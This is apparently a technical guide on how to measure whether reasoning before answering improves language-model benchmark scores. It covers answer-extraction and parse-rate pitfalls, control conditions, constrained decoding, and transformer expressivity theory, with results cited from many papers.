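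A structured output format can also add reasoning to a direct-answer baseline. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses JSON, a format made of named fields, for the responses in its "direct" baseline. The prompt lists a "reasoning" field before "final_answer". A model that fills in the fields in that order writes a short chain of thought before every answer.

To check that an answer is direct, an evaluator has to look at both the hidden and the visible output. Many providers report how many hidden reasoning tokens each reply used. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used these counts to measure how often models reasoned by default. ChatGPT's default model reasoned in 3 of 2,048 replies, Kimi K3 in 38% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 5 in 75% and GPT-6 Sol in 100%.

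A count of zero does not rule out reasoning in the visible text. The simplest check is the length of the reply, since a direct answer to the template above should contain only the label line. For less strict formats, Wang and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often accompany reasoning, and used the judge model to classify the responses. It is better to report how many direct replies contain reasoning than to drop them without comment, which could remove the harder items from only one side of the comparison.

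### When the model always reasons

Like the models already mentioned, Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. GLM-5.3 does too, and Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, warns that the usual parameter for switching off thinking does not work on this model.

If a model's reasoning can't be turned off through one service, another route to the same model is worth trying first. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* could not turn off GPT-5.6's reasoning through Amazon's Bedrock service, but OpenAI lists "none" as a supported effort level for that model.

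If no method produces direct answers, the evaluator can compare the model's lowest reasoning-effort setting with a higher one. This is a valid test of how much additional reasoning helps, but the low-effort score should not be reported as a direct-answer score. A small difference could mean that reasoning doesn't help with the task, or that the model already did all the reasoning it needed at the lowest setting.

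Another option is to compare the model with a closely related one that lacks built-in reasoning. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared the thinking version of Qwen3-235B with its official non-thinking counterpart, using the same provider, prompts and decoding settings. The thinking version scored 3.5 points higher on one set of tasks and 4.1 points higher on another. But the two versions were trained differently, so the difference is not purely the effect of reasoning.

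Sorting a model's replies by whether it happened to reason is not a good way to measure how reasoning affects accuracy. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* explains that Claude decides when and how much to think based on the complexity of each request. The replies without reasoning would therefore come mostly from easier items, and reasoning could appear to lower accuracy even if it helped on every item where the model used it.

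### Choosing what kind of justification to request

In the main justified-answer condition, the model should write its justification before the label, because a justification written afterward cannot affect the label. Putting the label first is still useful as a control.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to ask the model for free reasoning or quoted evidence. Quotations are easier to verify because a program can check whether they appear in the source text. But quoting only helps a model find the relevant words. For the kettle item, a model could quote both dates correctly and still miscount the days between them.

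Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested quoted evidence on 300 items from each of five datasets. Their prompts included two labelled examples per class. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Dataset | Label only | Quote, then label | Label, then quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.3% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84.3% | 83.3% | 87.0% |
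| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77.7% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Evidence Inference (medical treatments) | 80.9% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.5% |

Quoting evidence before answering raised accuracy by 7.9 points on Evidence Inference and 5.0 on HealthFC, and lowered it slightly on the other three datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 6.4 points on Evidence Inference and 3.2 on HealthFC. Both datasets contain long documents, so having to find evidence might help most when there is a lot of text to search.

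The gains are measured only on items with a valid quotation. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 produced one for 179 of the 300 items, and its accuracy on those was 88.8%. Its accuracy on all 300 would be 53.0% if every other label were wrong and 93.3% if every other label were right. On HealthFC, where 254 items had a valid quotation, the same calculation gives a range of 66.3% to 81.7%. On each dataset, the label-only score falls within the range, so these figures do not establish that quoting first helped.

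Elbakian and Carton found that the order of label and quotations mattered for GPT-4, although their paper's introduction describes it as unimportant. Giving the label first was significantly better on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. Label-first prompts also beat label-only prompts by 6.1 points on Evidence Inference and 10.2 on HealthFC. The quotations can't explain these gains because they came after the label. Possible causes include the wording of the prompt, the evidence in its examples and the choice of which responses to count.

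Short free-text justifications gave mixed results in a July 2026 benchmark of art-history questions. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, gave 12 models 871 questions in seven formats, from multiple choice to finding wrong words in a text. Each model answered every question twice, once with the answer alone and once with a required justification of two to four sentences.

All three Claude models improved, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gaining the most at 2.6 points. The GPT and Gemini models got worse, with GPT-5.4 Nano losing 6.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite losing 12.8. Spinaci and colleagues suggest that model families differ in how well they combine reasoning with structured output.

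Very little of this difference comes from ordinary multiple-choice questions. On those with a single correct answer, scores fell by 0.9 points on average, and no model's score changed by more than 4 points. The overall score gives each of the seven formats equal weight, so these questions can account for at most 0.6 of the 12.8 points that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost. Scores changed much more on tasks such as filling in blanks from a word list, where the changes ranged from −35.0 to +40.9 points.

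The design also makes the difference between model families hard to interpret. Spinaci and colleagues ran the Claude models at temperature 0 and the GPT and Gemini models at 1, with one response per question, so the scores that fell were also the noisier ones. They do not state the reasoning effort or whether the justification came before the answer. Thinking cannot be turned off in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for that model the test compared hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning plus a written justification.

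### One item per call, or many

Labelling many items in one prompt saves money because the instructions appear only once. *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested seven older models on six classification benchmarks and found that average accuracy fell from 75.5% with one item per prompt to 72.3% with several.

The way the prompt asked for the labels mattered more. Some prompts asked for the numbers of the items in each class instead of a label for each item. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower when the model listed the items for every class in one response, and 32.0 points lower when it used a separate response for each class. A batch prompt should therefore ask for one label per item, next to the item's number.

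Those prompts required only labels. Requiring a reason with each label creates a further problem, because everything the model wrote about earlier items remains in its context. By the tenth item, the context contains nine justifications, which may have settled how the model applies a definition or repeated an early mistake. This also invalidates the label-first control, since only the first label comes before any reasoning.

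Sending one item per call is the safer way to measure what reasoning adds. If the finished system will process items in batches, evaluators should use batches of that size in both conditions, shuffle the items between runs, and check that every item number comes back exactly once.

### Control conditions

The reasoning prompt changes several things at once, so a gain in accuracy does not show which change produced it. Each control below makes only some of those changes.

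| Condition | How to run it | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, repeated | Run the same direct prompt again | Variation between runs |
| Direct prompt, reworded | Try two or three other wordings | Sensitivity to the prompt |
| Label first, then reason | Fill the slot with "Write that line first, then explain which label fits." | The effect of asking for a reason, with no reasoning before the label |
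| Filler tokens | Put meaningless text, such as a row of dots, before the label | Extra length without reasoning |
| Vote among direct answers | Sample several labels and take the most common | Extra spending without reasoning |
| Evidence supplied | Add the relevant passage and ask for only the label | Finding the evidence, as opposed to applying the definition |

The label-first and filler controls work only if hidden reasoning is off. Otherwise, the model can reason before it writes its first visible token.

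Filler should be about as long as the reasoning it replaces, around 80 tokens for the kettle item. The model then gets a similar amount of extra processing before the label, but no written intermediate results to build on. When prefilling is unavailable, the evaluator can put the filler at the end of the prompt.

Supplied evidence can reveal the label. In WikiAttack, human annotators marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack, so an empty evidence field identifies a comment as harmless. GPT-4's accuracy on that dataset rose from 77.7% to 91.7% when it was given only the marked evidence, and some of that rise may come from this clue.

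Comparing a vote over several direct answers with one reasoned answer at equal cost requires a definition of equal cost. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, a direct answer has 2 and a reasoned answer has 80, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Measured in input tokens, a direct answer costs 200 + 5 × 2 = 210 and a reasoned answer costs 200 + 5 × 80 = 600, so about three direct answers cost the same as one reasoned answer. Matching the number of generated tokens instead would allow 40 direct answers, so the evaluator should state which measure they used.

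The votes also have to vary, which means sampling at a temperature above zero. If each of three independent votes has a 60% chance of being right on an item, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on that item. A model that answers INVALID every time gains nothing from more votes. If reasoning still beats voting when both use the same amount of compute, extra compute alone does not explain the gain.

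## When the output format sets the score

A model can classify nearly every item correctly and still score no better than guessing, because the score counts only the labels that the answer extractor can read. When reasoning raises a score, evaluators should therefore first check whether the answers became more accurate or only easier to extract.

### How unread answers lower the score

Let p be the parse rate, a the accuracy on the responses that the extractor can read, and k the number of labels. If the evaluator marks unreadable responses as wrong, an item counts as correct only when the extractor finds a label and that label is right:

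observed accuracy = p × a

Suppose the extractor can read an answer in 54% of a model's direct responses on a balanced two-label benchmark, and 95% of those answers are right. The score is 0.54 × 0.95 = 0.513, or about 51%. Out of 1,000 items, the model gets 513 right and 27 wrong, and the extractor finds no answer in the other 460.

An evaluator may instead fill the gaps with random labels, each of which is right with probability 1/k:

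observed accuracy = p × a + (1 − p)/k

The same responses now score 0.513 + 0.46/2 = 0.743, or 74%. If the evaluator drops the unreadable responses, the rest score 95%. Another drawback of random filling is that a model with no readable answers scores 1/k, the same as a model that guesses.

Now suppose the reasoning prompt produces a clear label line, so that the extractor reads 99% of the responses, and the accuracy on those is still 95%. The score jumps from 51% to 94%. To separate the two possible causes of a gain, write d for the direct condition and r for the reasoned one:

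gain = (p_r − p_d) × a_d + p_r × (a_r − a_d)

The first term, the part of the difference that comes from more readable answers, is 0.45 × 0.95 here, or about 43 points. The second term, the part that comes from more accurate answers, is zero.

The calculation cannot recover the model's accuracy on the unparsed answers. In the example, the model may have got anywhere from none to all of those 460 items right, so its accuracy on the whole benchmark could be between 51.3% and 97.3%. Dividing the score by the parse rate gives a fair estimate only if the unparsed items are about as hard as the others.

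### One benchmark, two answer phrases

The main results table of Kojima and colleagues (2022) shows how much of a gain can depend on how the evaluator asks for the final answer. They scored each task with two phrases, one tailored to the answer format, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple-choice questions, and the other simply "The answer is". Two of the tasks have yes-or-no answers: StrategyQA, whose questions depend on unstated intermediate facts, and Coin Flip, the coin-tracking task.

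| Task | Answer phrase | Direct | Reasoning first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Tailored | 12.7% | 54.8% | +42.1 |
| StrategyQA | "The answer is" | 54.3% | 52.3% | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | Tailored | 12.8% | 91.4% | +78.6 |
| Coin Flip | "The answer is" | 53.8% | 87.8% | +34.0 |

With the tailored phrase, reasoning seems to help enormously on both tasks, partly because the direct scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Both direct scores rise to about 54% with the plainer phrase. When each condition uses the phrase that gives it the higher score, the gain from reasoning falls from 42.1 points to 0.5 on StrategyQA but is still 37.6 points on Coin Flip. That remaining gain probably comes from working through the flips in writing, because the model had to track four possible flips and its direct answers were still close to chance with the better phrase.

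The low direct scores fit the parse-rate formula. If the readable answers were equally accurate under both phrases, the tailored phrase produced a readable yes or no on about 23% of StrategyQA items (12.7 ÷ 54.3).

Neither phrase was better on every task. On a set of questions about dates, direct answers scored 49.3% with the tailored phrase and 33.6% with "The answer is". An evaluator should therefore try several phrases in each condition on the tuning items.

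### When the extractor reads the wrong label

A parse rate of 100% does not guarantee a correct score, because an extractor can find a label in every response and still return the wrong one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes such an error on AG News, a benchmark for sorting news stories into four topics. The first parser searched each response for the topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world". If the chain of thought about a business story mentioned the world economy, the parser would label the story "world".

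The corrected parser looks for a topic in the last three lines. If it finds none, it takes the last topic named anywhere. With this parser, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and the share of reasoning steps whose removal changed Claude's answer fell from 73% to 3.5%. The second change would have reversed the paper's conclusion about Claude.

The original 27% looks like guessing because a parser that always returns "world" scores 25% if the four topics are equally common, whatever the model writes. Similarly, the search for "VALID" that also matches "INVALID" would score exactly 50% on direct answers to a balanced set of returns items.

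This kind of error mostly affects long responses because they mention more labels. It can therefore hide a gain from reasoning or make reasoning look harmful, whereas the tailored phrase on StrategyQA created a false gain.

Some low scores remain after the correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36% on AG News, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to the model's wrong conclusions, not to extraction. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 80% on the same task, so Gemini's raw responses are worth rechecking.

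### A score that no guesser would get

Basu and Chakraborty also had Kimi-K2.5 classify 100 film-review excerpts as positive or negative. It scored 3% when told to answer with just one of the two words, and 79% when it reasoned first.

A guesser would be right on 50 of the 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 3 is more than nine standard deviations too low. The exact probability of 3 or fewer correct guesses is

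(1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 items right. Kimi-K2.5 was not guessing.

It is much more likely that most of the 100 replies contained no label the parser could read than that 97 contained the wrong label. Six readable replies, half of them correct, would give 3%, and so would three readable replies that were all correct. If all 100 replies had contained a valid label, the model would have to distinguish the two sentiments reliably to be wrong so consistently, and swapping the labels would give 97%, well above the score with reasoning.

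Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi-K2.5 "cannot function without step-by-step prompting". To rule out a format problem, they tested three versions of the direct prompt, including one with a system message requiring an answer of exactly one word. The model scored 0% with all three, on both the film reviews and GSM8K.

A format problem explains these zeros at least as well, because a model that gives a label but cannot judge sentiment should score about 50%. Stricter wording also doesn't help when a reply is empty or cut off. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, had to exclude a reasoning model because it returned an empty reply every time under their cap of 256 tokens. It needed between 1,073 and 1,765 tokens to answer.

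The score alone doesn't show whether Kimi-K2.5 failed in the same way. The parse rate of its direct replies would help, as would reading a few of them. A model that never outputs a label without reasoning depends on reasoning in practice, but it may still be able to tell a good review from a bad one.

### Labels that take work to produce

Sometimes a model has to do extra work to turn its judgement into the required label. Each question in MMLU's Moral Scenarios section presents two short first-person stories and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one story and in the suburbs in the other. Each of the four lettered options stands for one combination of verdicts. The correct answer is C, which means that only the driving in the suburbs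 is wrong. To answer directly, the model has to judge both stories and convert the pair of judgements into a letter before it writes anything.

Two judgements are harder to get right than one, even without the letters. If a model judges each story correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability q². If q is 80%, it gets 64% of the pairs right.

Morris (2023), in *MMLU’s Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn’t Measure What You Think it Measures*, split each item into two yes-or-no questions and reported that accuracy was "37% better". This comparison needs care because chance is 50% for one story and 25% for a pair. If 37% is a relative improvement, the arithmetic alone could produce it, since a model that is right on 73% of single stories gets 53% of pairs, and 73 is 37% more than 53. If it means 37 percentage points, something else must contribute,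 because the gap between accuracy on single stories (q) and on pairs (q²) is never more than 25 points.

Morris's follow-up tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B are more informative. Morris kept both stories in one question but replaced the lettered options with short statements about each story. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched its accuracy on single stories, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. When Morris restored the lettered options but had the models judge each story in writing first, accuracy fell only slightly.

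Those two written judgements are a very short chain of thought. They can raise the score by making the letter easier to work out, without any improvement in moral judgement. The samples were small, though. Morris also agreed with a reader in the post's comments that the gap seems to disappear with GPT-4.

By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that an instruction to think step by step lowered the accuracy of Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, from 57.1% to 53.2%. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) also reports a drop in accuracy for GPT-4. With five worked examples in the prompt, Flan-PaLM scored 75.3% with reasoning and 68.0% without. The examples may have helped by showing how to turn two judgements into one letter.

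An evaluator who cares about the judgements can ask for each one separately and have a program combine them into the letter. Scoring the combined answers keeps the chance level at 25%, so the results can be compared fairly with those from the original format.

### A prompt that stopped a model from choosing

Sinhal and colleagues' work is a warning against blaming the wrong part of a format. They used MedGemma-27b-it, a medical model that takes both images and text, to sort small images of bowel tissue into nine types. In one prompt, they asked for the three most likely types with a probability for each. In another, they asked for a probability for all nine types and took the one with the highest probability as the model's label.

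On 10,004 images, accuracy was 38.2% when the model was asked for three numbers and 22.2% when it was asked for nine. On 7,180 images from another medical centre, the corresponding figures were 42.2% and 27.2%. Guessing would score 11.1%. Among images for which both replies were readable, asking for nine numbers instead of three lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on the first set and 13.4 on the second.

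But the nine-number prompt also ended with a sentence that forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Sinhal and colleagues removed that sentence in a follow-up on 1,800 images from each set. Accuracy rose by 18.8 points on one set and 19.1 on the other, and they could no longer detect a difference between asking for three numbers and asking for nine. On the first set, the share of readable replies favouring the most common tissue type fell from 81% to 21% when the sentence was removed.

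Sinhal and colleagues suspect that the ban on reasoning lowered accuracy, because the model wrote about 480 tokens per reply without the sentence and 86 with it. However, the three-number prompt reached the same accuracy with about 37 tokens, too few for much reasoning. The ban on choosing an answer may have mattered more. The experiment removed all three bans at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

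The token cap nearly hid this result. Without the sentence and with a 256-token cap, only 10% of the replies on the first set were readable, because most were cut off before reaching the numbers. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens made 86% readable.

MedGemma lost more than 20 points, while three other models lost between 2 and 5 on the same samples. A sentence meant to make replies easier to parse can change the predictions, so both conditions should use the same sentence wherever possible.

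### What to do with unanswered items

The histopathology study also shows that how unanswered items are scored can change the size of an effect. With the nine-number prompt, about 7.6% of replies were unreadable, and nearly all of those gave every type a probability of zero. They were unevenly distributed across images. On the first set, the model failed in this way on 46% of the images of fat tissue. When Sinhal and colleagues counted unreadable replies as errors, the losses grew from 14.8 to 17.3 points and from 13.4 to 16.9 points.

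The choice can also change how models rank. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models decide from interview transcripts whether a person showed a given symptom of depression. The models could abstain, and each got 52 of the 87 items right. The last column below gives their scores under the guessing formula, calculated from the same counts.

| Model | Items answered | Unanswered count as wrong | Unanswered dropped | Unanswered filled at random |
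|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | 69 | 59.8% | 75.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82 | 59.8% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83 | 59.8% | 62.7% | 62.1% |

Qwen-plus appears 12 points better than the others if the evaluator drops unanswered items, although it answered no more items correctly. It may be the better choice for someone who values caution, because it made fewer errors. Accuracy on answered items is useful for that purpose, but only when reported with the share of items answered.

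The safest main score for comparing direct answers with reasoning is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of benchmark items, in both conditions. A useful second check compares only the items with a readable answer in both conditions, though this can leave out the items on which one format fails.

Abstentions, refusals, empty replies and truncated replies also need separate counts. An abstention can be a sensible response to an unclear item, while a truncated reply usually means the evaluator set the output length limit too low.

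### Do strict output formats harm reasoning?

An evaluator can prevent most parse failures by requiring a strict format such as JSON, but researchers disagree about whether this lowers accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing format requests, which are instructions in the prompt, with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

Tam and colleagues started the current debate in 2024. According to Sinhal and colleagues' summary of that study, stricter output formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks but mostly raised it on classification tasks. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, JSON output scored 11 to 30 points higher than free text. The company dottxt replied that the study had compared constrained and unconstrained output unfairly.

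*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding by keeping the prompt fixed and switching constrained decoding on and off. In six open-weight models, the format request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the significant losses were on mathematics and logic puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, the four-option science benchmark, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect in either direction. Letting the model reason freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy.

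Asking for a particular output format did not, on average, lower the scores of three recent commercial models. However, enforcing XML through constrained decoding cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59.4 points.

Verma found the opposite pattern in three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while constrained decoding lowered it by 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. But the two studies roughly agree on Qwen3-8B, where constrained decoding lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Verma's test and about 2 in that of Lee and colleagues. The loss seems to depend heavily on the model, so an average over one group of models is a poor guide to another.

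Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking invalid tokens cannot hurt if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. Their proof is short. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer in the required form, and let Z be the probability it gives to permitted tokens, multiplied over each step of that answer. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling the rest changes the probability of the correct answer to

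P / Z

Since Z is at most 1, the result is never less than P. Suppose a model's next token is VALID with probability 40%, INVALID with probability 30% and something else with probability 30%. If VALID is correct, allowing only the two labels raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 0.40/0.70, or about 57%.

The proof assumes that the permitted answers include the correct one and that an answer in any other form counts as wrong. The condition that the reasoning stays the same matters most in comparisons with direct answers. If "something else" was the start of a calculation, allowing only the labels removes the chain of thought. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a case like this on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a function call (a set of named values for another program), because it no longer wrote any reasoning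 first. An ordinary JSON mode lowered accuracy by 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, models usually did better when they reasoned freely than when they reasoned inside JSON, but constraining the final answer after free reasoning helped. One of their methods lets the model reason freely and then switches to constrained decoding for the answer, which adds fewer than 15 tokens.

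This arrangement also suits a classification benchmark. The evaluator lets the model reason freely, restricts its final label to the valid ones, and applies the same restriction to direct answers. The restriction brings the parse rate close to 100%, but some of the forced labels may be guesses. Running a sample without the restriction shows how often the model would otherwise have given no valid label.

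### An audit routine

An evaluator can run most of these checks on saved responses, without calling the model again.

1. **Sort the responses.** For each condition, count those with one valid label, several labels, no label, a refusal, an empty reply, or a cut-off at the token cap. Include hidden reasoning when checking the cap. Verma traced an "impossible" score of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B to truncated thinking.
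2. **Compare the score with chance.** On a balanced benchmark with k labels and N items, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is √((1/k)(1 − 1/k)/N). With two labels and 500 items, that is 2.2 points, so a score below about 45% needs an explanation.
3. **Tabulate the extracted labels.** If one label accounts for nearly all of them, the extractor may be matching the wrong word, or the prompt may be pushing the model towards that label.
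4. **Read a random sample.** Take 100 responses from each condition, write down the label a person would read in each, and compare it with the extractor's. If all 100 match, the error rate is probably below 3%, since an extractor that misread 3% of responses would pass this test only about 5% of the time.
5. **Apply a second extractor.** Rescore everything with a different rule, such as the last label instead of the label line, and read the responses on which the two disagree. In one comparison by Sinhal and colleagues, the choice of extractor decided whether one measure of confidence beat another.
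6. **Recalculate the gain.** Work it out with unanswered items counted as wrong, and again using only items answered in both conditions. Then use the two-term formula to see how much of the gain comes from readability.
7. **Repair the weaker condition and rerun it.** Raise the cap, change the answer phrase or restrict the final label, testing each change on the tuning items first. If the direct score rises to meet the reasoned one, as it did on StrategyQA, the original gain came from the format.

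## Telling knowledge the model already had from reasoning done in the text

If a gain from reasoning before answering remains after the extraction checks, the model may have had the right label in some form before it wrote anything, or it may have had to work the label out in the text. People call both a "hidden capability", but the two cases support different claims about what the model can do.

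### Two meanings of "hidden capability"

In the earlier example, a model scores 50% on the returns benchmark with direct answers and 90% when it reasons first. If the cause is latent knowledge, whether the model remembered the label or computed it silently while reading the prompt, the direct score understates what it can do without writing out its reasoning. A company that needs a label-only filter might get close to 90% with a different prompt, a few labelled examples or some fine-tuning. A low direct score is also poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since another user may find a prompt that works.

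If written reasoning raises accuracy because it allows serial computation, the model works out the label only by writing the steps that lead to it. A claim about the model's ability then needs a condition, such as "labels 90% of items correctly if it can write about 80 tokens first". The model loses the ability under a tight length cap, and items that take more steps need more text. Further training sometimes removes the need for written steps, as when Mistral NeMo learned to apply one fixed classifier.

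### How written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, and all positions do this at the same time. The results of one layer become available only in the next. If one step needs the result of another, the two must happen in different layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions but not layers.

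Writing a token gets around this limit. The software feeds the token back in as input, so the next pass starts at the bottom layer with the last result already in the text. The model makes 80 passes to write an 80-token response, and each can build on the ones before.

The standard example is tracking shuffled objects. Put five objects in a row, A B C D E, and follow three instructions:

1. Swap the first and second objects: B A C D E.
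2. Swap the second and third objects: B C A D E.
3. Move the first object to the end: C A D E B.

Each row depends only on the row before it and the next instruction, so a model that writes out every row does one easy step per instruction. Answering directly is harder because the order of the instructions matters. For example, doing the second swap before the first gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. The coin-flip task is easier in this respect because only the number of flips matters, and a transformer can count them in parallel.

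A model can shorten the work by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds this way, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but the model has a fixed number of layers. For four objects or fewer, mathematicians know a method based on counting that takes the same number of rounds however long the list is, but they know of no such method for five.

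### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output and corresponds to a transformer's number of layers.

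The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to combine shuffles in pairs. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
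|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can do |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The shuffle tracker is a finite automaton with one state for each of the 120 possible orders of five objects, so a transformer can track any list of shuffles if it writes about one step per instruction. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives a tighter bound for the second row, under which a transformer that writes only about log n steps is still confined to TC⁰. A very short chain may therefore add no computational power on long inputs.

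The claim that a transformer cannot track five objects without writing out intermediate steps rests on an unproved assumption, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If the two classes were equal, some fixed-depth circuit would track five objects through a list of any length. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question was still open in September 2026. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

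The theory also has little bearing on short inputs, because a large enough circuit can store every answer for any single input length. The theorems identify tasks that must eventually require written steps as the items get longer. The kettle item needs two intermediate results, and nothing in the theorems prevents a model from computing both without writing them down. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model needs written steps on a particular benchmark.

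### Erasing the reasoning

He and colleagues connect the theory to such experiments by proving that if an evaluator replaces a finished chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, accuracy can't exceed the best score any fixed-depth circuit could reach on the task. For tracking five objects through long random lists, that score is essentially what guessing would achieve, again assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

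They then trained small transformers on the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps. Models that wrote out every arrangement scored 100% on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Other models learned to answer without writing out the arrangements. A two-layer model kept track of only about the first 8 shuffles, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110, however long the list was. Models that wrote some but not all of the arrangements scored no better than guessing.

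The results for full-sized models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the same task in words, as an object turning between 60 named orientations. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. With filler of the same length, or no chain at all, none of the Qwen3 models scored above 3%. But they did just as badly on a version equivalent to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, which a transformer can in principle do in a single pass for a list of any length. Their failure without a chain therefore reflects what they had learned more than a limit on what transformers can compute.

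Erasing a model's written reasoning shows which mathematics problems the model can solve without it. When their reasoning was erased, four open-weight reasoning models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, but still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. The largest model solved the most. The accuracy gain on a benchmark can therefore be an average over problems that need written steps and problems that don't.

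### Dots, and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues ran two controls in their original 2022 paper to find out why reasoning before answering helped on GSM8K. They tested both controls on PaLM 540B and LaMDA 137B, an earlier Google model.

In one control, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers, which suggests that extra tokens alone don't produce the gain. This evidence is limited, though, because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, which is usually much shorter than a full chain of thought.

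In the other control, the worked examples gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The prompt still contained the same worked solutions, which might have helped the model use relevant knowledge, but accuracy again stayed near the direct score. The worked solutions alone were therefore not enough to produce the gain, which required reasoning before the answer.

A third variation had the model write only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems with one or two steps but did little for GSM8K. The model seems to have needed written reasoning to turn a longer story into an equation.

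Together, these results support the serial computation explanation for GSM8K and those models. They do not show whether a more capable model could do the same computation without writing out the steps.

### Filler tokens in newer models

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) replaced a large model's reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) trained small transformers that could use dots to solve artificial problems they couldn't solve when answering immediately. One problem was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The model can check many triples in parallel, so extra positions help even if they contain only dots. The models learned to do this only with specially designed training.

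Newer general-purpose models can make some use of filler without being trained for the task. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The models were instructed to answer immediately with a number. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300, or from 1 to 100 for arithmetic, followed the problem. Another condition repeated the problem 5 or 10 times.

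| Model and task | Direct | Filler | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2, arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

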